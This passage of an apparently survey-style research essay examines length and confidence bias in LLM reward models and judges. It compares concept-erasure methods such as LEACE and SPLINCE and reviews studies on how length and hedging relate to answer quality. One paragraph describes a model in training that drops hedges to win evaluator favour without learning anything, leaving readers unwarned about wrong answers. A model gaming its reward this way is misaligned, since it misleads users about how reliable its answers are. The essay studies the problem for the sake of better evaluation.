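In fairness research, plain independence is called statistical parity, and independence given the label is called equalised odds. The two generally conflict, and Veitch and colleagues warn that imposing the wrong one may fail to produce invariance or may discard more information than necessary. They tested this by training classifiers with a penalty for score distributions that differed with the feature. In one test, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks correlated with the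 star rating. The rating came before the text, so the correct condition was independence given the rating. With that penalty, switching the marks changed 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the plain-independence penalty was 2.8%, and making that penalty strong enough to improve invariance reduced accuracy. On real reviews where the label came first, plain independence made the classifier more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

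The theorem of Veitch and colleagues doesn't cover the common-cause diagram, because it assumes that anything length doesn't affect is also statistically independent of length. Length doesn't affect thoroughness, but the two are statistically dependent. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases their procedure is too conservative and throws away useful information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds the same loss into its definition of a "bias-free" hidden factor, which must be independent of the suspect attribute. Thoroughness therefore counts as spurious, because thorough answers are longer.

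Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule that covers this case. An invariant function must be independent of the feature once the analyst holds fixed a set of variables that accounts for the non-causal links between the function and the feature. In the common-cause case, the variable to hold fixed is thoroughness.

| Diagram | Is invariance to length the right aim? | How correct scores relate to length |
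|---|---|---|
| Sway only | Yes | Not at all |
| Common cause | Yes | Not at all among equally thorough answers |
| Room for content | Only with content held fixed | Not at all among answers with the same content |
| Wanted length | No | As far as readers' wishes do |

An evaluator's scores shouldn't always have to be independent of length given quality. A perfect evaluator would usually meet this requirement, but an imperfect one can fail it without giving length itself any weight. Suppose an evaluator rightly rewards thoroughness but can't recognise clarity. Of two equally good answers, the longer is likely to be more thorough and less clear, so it will score higher.

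Passing an independence test doesn't prove invariance. Suppose an evaluator passes half of all short answers and half of all long ones. Length might never change a verdict, or lengthening an answer might change every verdict, turning half from fail to pass and the other half from pass to fail. Fawkes and Evans show that both possibilities fit the same data, and that no set of independence conditions limits how often the feature changes the outcome.

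*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) proves that invariance and plain independence are equivalent when the feature distorts the recorded label but not the true outcome, as when raters favour long answers. The proof assumes that no causal effects exactly cancel, which is often reasonable but less so for confidence. If an evaluator followed the ideal scores, stating an answer without hedging would raise its score when it is right and lower it when it is wrong. On a test set where half the answers are right, these effects cancel, and the evaluator would appear to ignore tone.

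Linear concept erasure imposes a linear form of unconditional independence. Erasing length makes every weighted sum of the hidden state's entries uncorrelated with length, including a reward model's score. The method removes this correlation whether it came from bias, thoroughness or useful content.

### What removing the correlation costs

A small example shows how much this matters. Let Q be an answer's quality and L its length, both standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be their correlation. The evaluator sees quality perfectly but adds an unwarranted b points for each standard deviation of length:

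S = Q + bL.

This fits the common-cause diagram. Fitting a straight line to the scores against length gives a slope of ρ + b, where ρ comes from quality and b from bias. Removing all correlation with length subtracts the whole slope:

S − (ρ + b)L = Q − ρL.

The bias b is gone, but so is everything about quality that length could have predicted. The correlations with true quality are

untouched score: (1 + bρ) / √(1 + 2bρ + b²)

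cleaned score: √(1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.6 and b = 0.5, the original score has a correlation of 0.96 with quality, and the cleaned score has a correlation of 0.80. If quality and length are jointly normal, cleaning lowers the chance that the evaluator picks the better of two random answers from 90.5% to 79.5%.

For positive b, removal helps only if b exceeds ρ / (1 − 2ρ²). At ρ = 0.6 that threshold is 2.14, so the evaluator would have to weight length more than twice as heavily as quality before removal helped. As b grows, the untouched score becomes mostly a measure of length, which still has a correlation of ρ with quality. Once ρ is above 1/√2, or about 0.71, removal never helps, because ranking answers by length alone beats the cleaned score.

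| ρ | Untouched, with b = 0.5 | Cleaned | Removal wins if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 2.14 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 35 |

Removal is worthwhile when length is only weakly related to quality, but not when the relationship is strong. The size of the bias alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it.

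Subtracting only bL would recover Q exactly, but this requires knowing b. Comparing scores with lengths gives only the sum, ρ + b = 1.1. To separate the two, a developer needs quality labels or pairs of answers that differ only in length. The estimate can be rough, though. At ρ = 0.6, an error of 0.3 in either direction still leaves the corrected score with a correlation of at least 0.96 with quality.

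The bias can also be negative. Fein and colleagues report overcorrection in newer reward models trained to eliminate length bias. With ρ = 0.6 and b = −0.3, the evaluator penalizes length, yet its scores correlate 0.35 with length because better answers tend to be longer. Someone who mistook that correlation for leftover bias and removed it would increase the penalty. Removal would help only if b were below −0.6.

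All these figures hold for a fixed population of answers. If writers pad their answers until length no longer correlates with quality, ρ falls to 0 and the unedited score has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. An edit fitted to the old answers still subtracts 1.1L, which leaves Q − 0.6L and lowers the correlation to 0.86. An edit fitted to the new answers recovers Q. Training a model against the evaluator can cause this kind of change.

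### Why preference data can't identify the diagram

A developer can't always choose between the four diagrams using preference data, because more than one can fit the data equally well. Suppose raters' choices follow the score T + 0.5L exactly, where T is thoroughness and L is length. On one account, quality is T and the raters are biased towards length. On another, quality is T + 0.5L, because readers like longer answers for their own sake, and the raters are unbiased. Both accounts predict the same choice probabilities for every pair of answers, so collecting more comparisons won't distinguish them. The developer should subtract 0.5L if the first account is true and leave the score alone if the second is.

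In practice, preference data don't determine even the raters' scores that well. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give three conditions under which comparisons reveal how raters would judge any pair. Each recorded choice must be the one the rater would make for that pair, nothing unobserved may influence both which answers people see and which they prefer, and every combination of the relevant features must be possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the learned reward is only partially identified and also depends on how the method combines different people's preferences and which comparisons the dataset covers.

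Ordinary data collection can easily break these conditions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive complex, jargon-filled answers, and prefer detailed answers. If users write their own prompts and then rate the replies, expertise affects both the prompts and the ratings. A reward model trained on the pooled data might learn that detail suits everyone. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can separate their effects.

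Comparing different raters helps only if their biases differ. Ng and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, one can recover the factors that all raters share, which they treat as the legitimate ones. They acknowledge that this method can't distinguish a true cause from a spurious factor that every rater relies on. Raters may well all rely on length in this way.

Kim and colleagues point out that when a natural answer gets longer, its content usually changes too, so observing ordinary pairs of answers can't isolate the effect of length. They instead experiment with generated pairs, some with the same meaning at different lengths and others with different content at similar lengths. They assume that an answer separates approximately into content and length, that a model can change one while preserving the other, and that any preference between answers of similar length reflects the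 quality of the content. If the pairs are good, the developer can use them to measure how much the evaluator rewards length by itself, which is b in the example. To learn whether readers value length by itself, the developer still has to ask them or measure how well the answers serve them.

Lamparth and colleagues call corrections such as projection associational, because they remove a statistical relationship in a particular set of answers rather than the causal contribution of length.

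### Where the comparison with discrimination breaks down

The mathematics of fairness research applies to evaluators more easily than the reasons behind it do. If Z is a person's race, counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness. But an evaluator that scores long answers differently from short ones harms no protected group. A college might accept a less accurate admissions policy because it owes applicants equal treatment. A correction that makes an evaluator less accurate has no such benefit to offset the loss. Nilforoshan and colleagues objected that causal constraints can leave everyone worse off, and that objection is therefore stronger here than it was for college admissions.

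Length and tone can also be effects of quality. Anthis and Veitch assume that nothing else in the diagram causes the protected class, which is reasonable for race. But a writer who knows the answer often sounds sure because of that knowledge, so confidence is evidence that the answer is right for an evaluator that can't check the facts. Most people would object to using race as evidence about an individual applicant even if it predicted something, but there is no comparable objection to taking a hedge as a sign of doubt.

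Counterfactuals about length are in one respect easier to test than counterfactuals about race, because an editor can shorten an answer and submit it to the evaluator again. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment for race. Anthis and Veitch imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask whether, if Bob were White, his parents would be White too and he would have grown up in the same neighbourhood. But a text has many shorter versions, so the result of the length test depends on what the editor cuts. Wang and colleagues remark that turning a response of length 100 into its counterpart of length 50 is very hard.

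Writers can also change an answer's length and confidence at will, whereas applicants can't change their race to get into a college. Suppose that confident answers are right 80% of the time and hedged answers 40% of the time. An evaluator that can't check facts will then be more accurate if it prefers confident answers. But a model in training can drop its hedges without learning anything new. Tone then no longer predicts correctness, and readers get no warning about the answers that are right only 40% of the time.

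## What the mathematics of projection removes

How much legitimate signal projection removes depends first on which answers the developer used to estimate the bias direction.

### Matched pairs and natural answers

Suppose an evaluator's hidden state has two entries, length ℓ and quality q, on perpendicular axes, and its score is ℓ + q. The score should not depend on length at all, so an ideal edit would remove ℓ and leave q.

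With matched pairs, quality cancels, so the direction is (1, 0) and projection leaves exactly q.

Natural answers, which people or models wrote without any such control, are cheaper to collect. The developer sorts them into long and short and subtracts the averages. Suppose that length and quality, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.75. The long group then exceeds the short group by three quarters as much in quality as in length. The direction is (1, 0.75), which rescales to (0.8, 0.6), the mixed direction from the ibuprofen example. An answer's component along it is 0.8ℓ + 0.6q, and the score gives the direction a weight of 1.4, so full projection leaves

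ℓ + q − 1.4(0.8ℓ + 0.6q) = 0.16q − 0.12ℓ.

The weight on quality has fallen by 84%, and the longer of two equally good answers now scores lower. The loss is this large because the score rises in the direction (1, 1), only 8 degrees from (0.8, 0.6), so removing (0.8, 0.6) also removes most of (1, 1).

A weaker edit does less damage. At half strength the score is 0.58q + 0.44ℓ, which still rewards length but tracks quality slightly better than the original.

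| Strength α | Remaining score | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | q + ℓ | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.58q + 0.44ℓ | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | 0.24q − 0.01ℓ | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.20q − 0.06ℓ | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.16q − 0.12ℓ | 0.66 | 0 |

At a strength of 0.9 the ranking is almost perfect, yet the scores still have a correlation of 0.74 with length, as they should, because better answers are longer in these data. A developer who keeps raising the strength until that correlation disappears goes past the best setting, and all the harm occurs between 0.9 and 1. The best strength of 0.9 is specific to this invented evaluator. Finding it for a real one requires quality labels or matched pairs, and a developer who has matched pairs can use them to estimate the right direction instead.

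As in the ibuprofen example, the usual test makes the better edit look worse. It checks whether a linear classifier can still predict length from the activations of natural answers. The classifier can still predict length after the edit based on matched pairs, because q is correlated with length, but not after the edit that leaves 0.16q − 0.12ℓ.

### Repeated projection and the equal-means theorem

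Much of the research on erasure has nevertheless aimed to pass that test. Ravfogel and others introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP) in 2020. In this method, a researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the feature, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats the process on what remains until no classifier does better than chance. Joshi and colleagues used this kind of repeated projection to remove word overlap.

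Each extra round can remove legitimate signal. On the natural answers above, the first classifier would rely on the length axis, and projecting that out leaves q, the ideal result. But q still predicts length, so the second round removes q as well and nothing is left. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) report in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP also makes random changes to the representation. They study experiments that delete a linguistic property to see whether a model's performance drops. If the deletion also disturbs unrelated information, a drop doesn't show that the model needed the property. Likewise, if an edit to an evaluator disturbs unrelated information, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that the evaluator needed what the edit was meant to remove.

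*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repetition with a single formula, based on a theorem about *linear guardedness*. Activations linearly guard a feature if no linear predictor of the feature beats the best constant guess under any convex loss, a class that includes the usual training losses for classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Length, for example, is guarded only if long and short answers have identical mean activations, and any difference between the means lets some linear predictor beat the constant guess.

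One half of the proof is short. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss can't go up if each answer's hidden state is replaced by the average for its class. If the class averages are all equal, the predictor then gives every answer the same output, so it was never better than a constant. Equal means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the feature and every entry of the hidden state. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together, in their original units.)

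Full-strength projection along the difference of means hides the feature completely, at least on the answers used to compute it. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, hides it no better but changes the activations as little as possible, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new. Belrose and colleagues show that the same formula is optimal for every distance defined by an inner product, including ordinary Euclidean distance.

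The method has three steps. It first centres and *whitens* the activations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions and no two entries are correlated. It then projects out the direction associated with the feature, and finally reverses the whitening. For a feature with two classes, such as long and short, this comes to

h′ = h − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d,

where d is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

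Ordinary projection and LEACE both move an activation along d, but by different amounts. Ordinary projection subtracts the activation's whole component along d, whatever put it there. LEACE subtracts an amount based on the best linear estimate of the feature. In the example, the best estimate of length is simply ℓ, so LEACE subtracts ℓ times (1, 0.75) and leaves the hidden state (0, q − 0.75ℓ). The score becomes

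q − 0.75ℓ.

Ordinary projection left a score 0.16 times the one LEACE left, so the two edits rank answers identically, and both edited scores have a correlation of 0.66 with quality. LEACE keeps differences between answers more than six times as large, which matters when the score also contains noise or other features.

With a more biased evaluator, the two methods can rank answers in exactly opposite orders. Suppose the score is 2ℓ + q. LEACE again leaves q − 0.75ℓ, but ordinary projection leaves 0.24ℓ − 0.32q, which is −0.32 times the LEACE score, so better answers score lower on average after ordinary projection. In this example, the reversal happens whenever the evaluator's weight on length is more than 4/3 of its weight on quality. Both methods leave the activations equally free of linear information about length.

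With either method, the developer must choose which answers to use. Fitting LEACE to matched pairs gives a direction that reflects only the difference within pairs, and LEACE's guarantee then covers only those pairs. If the developer fits LEACE to natural answers, it also removes the part of quality that correlates with length.

### Protecting the covariance with a task label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) point out in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that erasure often degrades useful signals, a problem Kumar and colleagues analysed in 2022. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLINCE (originally called SPLICE and renamed for publication at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS), removes all covariance between the activations and the unwanted feature while leaving their covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Among all linear edits that meet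 both conditions, it changes the activations least.

SPLINCE is an oblique projection. An ordinary projection moves each point at a right angle onto the subspace that remains. An oblique projection moves it at a slant, and SPLINCE sets the angle so that it removes the direction tied to the feature and leaves the direction tied to the label unchanged.

No edit can remove the feature and keep the label if the two share a direction after whitening. This can happen when length and quality are perfectly correlated. It can also happen when they aren't, if the evaluator has no separate representation of quality and uses length as a proxy for it.

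In the two-axis example, with q as the label, SPLINCE leaves a score of 4(q − 0.75ℓ). Its covariance with quality is still 1.75, but its correlation with quality falls from 0.94 to 0.66. With only two entries, erasing length leaves a single direction, so SPLINCE can restore the covariance only by scaling that direction up. The multiplier is 4 here, but it would be 10 if the correlation between length and quality were 0.9, and 100 if it were 0.99. A real hidden state has many more entries, and some may carry evidence of quality that doesn't depend on length.

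A second theorem by Holstege and colleagues shows that all methods that erase the same subspace lead to the same predictions if developers refit the final layer without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). This is because the new weights can undo any stretching or slanting of the directions that survive. For a feature with two classes, LEACE and SPLINCE erase the same single direction, so they lead to the same predictions after such a refit.

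The choice therefore matters mainly for frozen evaluators, whose final weights are not refitted after the edit. In the example with the score 2ℓ + q, refitting would correct the reversed ranking.

Holstege and colleagues report that, on two benchmarks, SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than earlier methods. In Bias in Bios, a classifier identifies people's occupations from short biographies, and the feature to remove is gender. Winobias tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right occupation even when a gender stereotype points to the wrong one. By the second theorem, any advantage over LEACE must come from refitting with regularisation or from keeping the weights frozen. Both benchmarks have reliable labels, since a biography's occupation is known and a Winobias sentence has a correct reading. Labels for the quality of an open-ended answer are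 much less reliable.

If the task label is biased, SPLINCE preserves the bias. Suppose a developer erases length from a reward model and uses recorded preferences as the task label, but the raters favoured confident answers as well as long ones. SPLINCE then preserves the covariance that comes from tone, so the evaluator keeps its preference for confidence along with its ability to recognise good answers. The raters' preference for length also inflates the covariance that SPLINCE has to preserve. Since the edit can't use length itself, it compensates by giving more weight to other features that predicted high ratings.

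### Separating the two parts of a natural direction

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show exactly how a direction from natural data mixes a feature with a task label. They study image embeddings, the lists of numbers that a vision model produces for a picture, but the identity holds for any representation. Applied to an evaluator, let g be the share of answers that are good. Among good and bad answers respectively, let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances between the hidden state and being long, s₁ and s₀ the shares that are long, and m₁ and m₀ the average hidden states. Then

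Cov(h, long) = g c₁ + (1 − g) c₀ + g(1 − g)(s₁ − s₀)(m₁ − m₀).

The first two terms measure the difference between equally good long and short answers. The last term arises only because good answers are more often long.

Suppose ℓ and q in the two-axis example take only the values 1 and −1. Half the answers are good, and 87.5% of the good ones and 12.5% of the bad ones are long, which gives the same correlation of 0.75. The first two terms add up to (0.22, 0), which lies entirely along the length axis. The last term is (0.28, 0.375), so the total is (0.5, 0.375), which rescales to the unit vector (0.8, 0.6). More than half of what the developer would call the length direction comes from length's association with quality.

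He and colleagues propose a variant, task-conditional LEACE, that erases only the differences within each label group. In the example, it finds the direction (1, 0) and leaves a score of 1.75q, which ranks answers perfectly, but length can still be read from the activations overall because quality predicts it. They prove that if the feature and the label are associated, no representation can carry a linear signal of the label while hiding the feature both overall and within each label group. This is the linear counterpart of the conflict between statistical parity and equalised odds.

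They also derive a way to predict what erasing a feature overall will cost. Let β be the share of long answers that are good minus the share of short answers that are good. Suppose that the evaluator picks the good answer over the bad one 92% of the time when both have the same length, and that erasure doesn't change this. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each group, its accuracy on a good long answer against a bad short one falls to

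Φ((1 − β)Δ / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is the gap between good and bad scores in standard deviations, here 2. At β = 0.75, that accuracy is 64%. In the population just described, 77% of all comparisons between a good and a bad answer are of this kind. Accuracy on the rare comparisons of a good short answer with a bad long one rises to 99%, but overall accuracy still drops from 92% to 71%.

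Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung after erasing information about chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Before erasure, a linear classifier ranked an image with a collapsed lung above one without 90.7% of the time. LEACE reduced this to 73.1%, and most of the loss came from comparing images that had both a collapsed lung and a tube with images that had neither. Task-conditional LEACE reduced it to 86.5%. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the strongest classifiers detected the tube about equally well after either edit, despite the larger loss under LEACE.

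He and colleagues refitted their classifiers after each edit, so these losses don't depend on a frozen final layer. With refitted linear classifiers, SPLINCE's results were within 0.9 percentage points of LEACE's, as the second theorem implies. A small neural network trained on the LEACE output still reached 89.7%, down from 91.8%, so most of the information about the diagnosis survived in a form that a weighted sum, such as a reward model's final layer, can't use.

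The advantage of conditional erasure depends on how strongly the two attributes are associated. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Task-conditional LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss from comparisons across groups in the third of pairs with the strongest association. It did slightly worse than LEACE in the third with the weakest, since it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Task-conditional LEACE also needs enough examples of every combination of attributes. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. Good short answers and bad long ones could be similarly scarce in preference data.

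Conditional erasure also requires labels for which answers are good. If those labels come from raters who like long answers, they include part of the raters' bias, and the method keeps that part as legitimate signal.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

These guarantees all concern averages, but an evaluator compares individual answers. Suppose that after erasure every short answer scores 0, while long answers score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so the scores have no linear relationship with length, but long answers still win 90% of their comparisons with short ones. He et al. note more generally that a linear score can still rank one group above the other when their means are equal.

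Best-of-N selection depends even more on extreme scores. If long answers have the same average score as short ones but twice the spread, the highest of many scores will usually belong to a long answer. An audit of average scores would find no length bias, even though users would mostly see long answers.

The number of outputs a judge can give also affects whether it reveals an erased feature. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed that a classifier that sees only erased activations can't reveal the feature through its predictions if it has two possible outputs, under assumptions that include a simplified family of classifiers. With more outputs, it sometimes can. Their example has four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane, with the feature present in two opposite quarters. No straight line separates the points with the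 feature from those without it, but a classifier with four outputs can identify the quarter, which reveals the feature exactly. A judge that grades answers from 1 to 4 could leak length in this way even if a judge that gives only pass or fail did not.

The problem is larger when a judge is edited at an inner layer, because the layers above aren't linear and can use traces that no linear classifier detects. In the experiments with faces, linear classifiers trained on the LEACE output did little better than chance on new images, ranking a face with the attribute above one without it 54% to 55% of the time. Small neural networks did so 86% to 90% of the time. Belrose and colleagues suggest *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn to make it harder for later layers to rebuild the feature, but it still erases only what is linearly readable at each layer.

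Erasing the nonlinear traces as well removes more of the useful signal. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the whole distribution of activations, not only the mean, the same for each class. They tested it on the 399,423 biographies in Bias in Bios, using activations from BERT, an older language model. Before erasure, a neural network could identify a person's gender 99.4% of the time and their occupation 80.0% of the time. With 150 of the 768 dimensions left, accuracy on gender fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% for random guessing, but accuracy on occupation also fell, to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both were 54.1%. Some loss of accuracy on occupation was unavoidable because gender and occupation are related in these biographies, but going from 150 dimensions to 50 lowered accuracy on gender by less than two points and accuracy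 on occupation by more than eleven.

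## Measurements of how far length and confidence track quality

How much legitimate signal an evaluator loses when a length direction is removed depends on how closely length correlates with quality in the answers it grades. The examples so far assumed a correlation. Researchers who have measured it find that it varies by task and is sometimes negative.

### Information mass and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked why longer answers win. They used AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a language-model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins. Hu and colleagues assume that the quality an evaluator sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

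Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x).

*Desirability*, D, is the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer. It reflects correctness, consistency and toxicity, and by definition it does not depend on length. *Information mass*, H, is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. It grows with the word count.

To test desirability, researchers had GPT-4 write biased, illogical or toxic answers with about the same entropy as its ordinary answers. These lost most of their comparisons with the ordinary answers. In the most informative test, the researchers pasted the ordinary answer three times in a row. This tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%, so the judge was not simply preferring longer answers.

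To test information mass, they asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers with no other constraint. In the judge's comparisons with ordinary answers, the concise answers won 16% of the time and the detailed answers won 66%. Ten reward models all scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.1 for detailed, 3.2 for ordinary and 1.2 for concise. People chose the concise answers 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62%. They therefore shared most of the judge's preference for detail in this test, although people can be biased towards length too.

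Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, whether or not the reader needs it, so the padded ibuprofen answer would also gain information mass from its facts about how common headaches are. The framework also defines desirability as independent of length, so it cannot account for later studies, which found some tasks where longer answers are more often right and others where they are more often wrong.

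### JudgmentBench and the length inversion

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built answers with a known order of quality. For each of 30 legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers under prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance. Fifty-one lawyers then made 1,530 pairwise choices. The longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons, so always picking it would have been far more accurate than the lawyers, who chose the better answer in only 66.9%. The link between length and quality is partly a product of the design, because a model told to be complete and nuanced writes more.

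The better answer was nearly always the longer one, so how often each evaluator chose the better answer is also roughly how often it chose the longer one. GPT-5.4, used as a judge, chose the better answer about 60% of the time, less often than the lawyers as a group. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose it about 74% of the time, and the seven lawyers with 20 years or more chose it 56% of the time. The senior lawyers may have been less swayed by length, or may have given less credit to the extra analysis.

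Yang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and quality by reversing which answer was longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to reverse the difference in word count. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 3,000. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

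Suppose that the rewriting reversed the contribution of length, L, and left the contribution of everything else, Q, unchanged. Then

win rate before = 50% + Q + L

win rate after = 50% + Q − L,

which gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length would account for about 66% of the excellent answers' original advantage over chance, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

Yang and colleagues do not describe this 66% as bias. A model given 2,000 more words may use them for analysis that a lawyer rightly values. In that case, lengthening the weaker answer improved it, and L includes substance. Redrafting the answer until it reached the required word count may also have changed its quality in other ways.

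In the original data, the lawyers chose the better answer 64% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 66% when it was largest. This suggests they were using a rule of thumb. If they were crediting useful content, a bigger difference should have helped more, unless the longest answers also contained more padding.

### Longer because unsure, longer because finished

On short factual questions, extra words can be a sign of a poor answer. In *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2025) gave 14 models questions whose correct answers are only a few words long and asked them to answer as concisely as possible. The models often wrote more than they needed to. When asked for the size of a dataset, one replied "It is very large" instead of 3029. Others repeated the question or listed several candidate answers. Zhang and colleagues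 call this *verbosity compensation* and compare it to how people hesitate when they are unsure.

Each reply's score was its recall, the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. On questions about research papers, concise replies averaged 57.8% and verbose ones 44.3%. The gap was 6.2 points on questions that require combining several documents, and 4.4 points on questions about whole books and film scripts. Recall favours longer replies, which have more chances to include the right word, so these figures probably understate the difference. One exception was Gemini Pro 1.0, which scored 10 points higher on the books and scripts when it was verbose.

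Verbose replies also had higher measured uncertainty on all five datasets. An earlier version of the paper, *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024), suggests that when a model is unsure, no informative first word stands out, so it opens with something safe, such as the start of the question, and then needs more words to finish the sentence.

These comparisons use replies to different questions, and a hard question can make a reply both long and wrong. An evaluator usually compares two answers to the same question, where the difference could be smaller.

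Length had the opposite meaning in a study of multi-step reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward attempts from reinforcement learning. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found some that distinguished the two groups. Simple checks suggested that these features mostly tracked whether the model had finished, rather than how well it had reasoned. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward attempts and 69% of the low-reward ones, and the median lengths were 1,211 and 453 words, respectively.

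Nagilla and colleagues used AUC to measure how well simple cues separated high-reward attempts from low-reward ones. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random high-reward attempt above a random low-reward one, so guessing gives 0.5. Length alone gave 0.60, so the two groups overlapped a good deal despite their very different median lengths. Adding two more cues, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer, raised this to 0.70, though that figure varied widely between test splits. A classifier given the words of the attempt reached 0.84.

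An attempt that never reaches an answer is of little use, so finishing is a legitimate reason for a higher score. But finishing differs from reasoning well, and a length direction estimated from attempts like these would partly capture whether an attempt finished.

A general preference for length can also outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short.

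### How well hedging predicts mistakes

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin et al., 2026) measured how often five models with downloadable weights hedged without being asked to. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so a hedge is evidence of a mistake. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones by their wording was only 0.56. The models were told to answer concisely, which may have discouraged hedging.

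The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If an evaluator received one right and one wrong answer at random from this collection, both or neither would be hedged in about 70% of cases. In the rest, the hedged answer would be the wrong one about 72% of the time. A preference for unhedged answers would therefore help an evaluator that can't check facts, but not often.

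Hedges can be more informative about accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines a system in which a model reports its own knowledge separately from the information in its sources. With a Qwen model, claims worded as confident or certain were right 79.9% of the time, those with "I believe" or "likely" 41.7%, and those with "not sure" or "possibly" 28.3%. The order was the same with a Llama model. But the Qwen model used no such wording in 67% of its answers, and those were right 58.7% of the time.

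The same phrase can also reflect different levels of confidence in different tasks. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and counting how many contradicted it, then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the confidence in individual sentences by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. The error was larger on other datasets for all 13 models. For most models, the order of phrases by confidence was similar across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when unhedged sentences were excluded.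 A hedging direction fitted on one task may therefore carry a different amount of legitimate signal on another.

Tone is more useful when combined with other evidence, as the ideal scores for confidence implied. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the uncertainty a model expresses with how much the meaning of its answers varies. A mismatch between the two predicted false statements better than the variation in meaning alone.

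Well-placed hedges help readers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to all of an AI system's wrong statements and none of its correct ones. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of the correct ones did not change significantly. When the system placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged statements were correct, and hedging made people rate those as less likely to be correct.

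Reward models do not make this distinction. Given a hedged and an unhedged wrong answer, every reward model that Fein and colleagues tested significantly preferred the unhedged one. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Hedging is evidence that an answer may be wrong, but that can't justify preferring the unhedged wrong answer, because both answers are wrong and only the hedged one warns the reader.

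### Adjusting for length by regression

Leaderboards rank models, and their designers have tried to stop length from distorting the rankings. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what a model's win rate would be if its answers had the same length as the baseline's. They fit the judge's verdicts with

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model + φ·tanh(length difference / s) + instruction),

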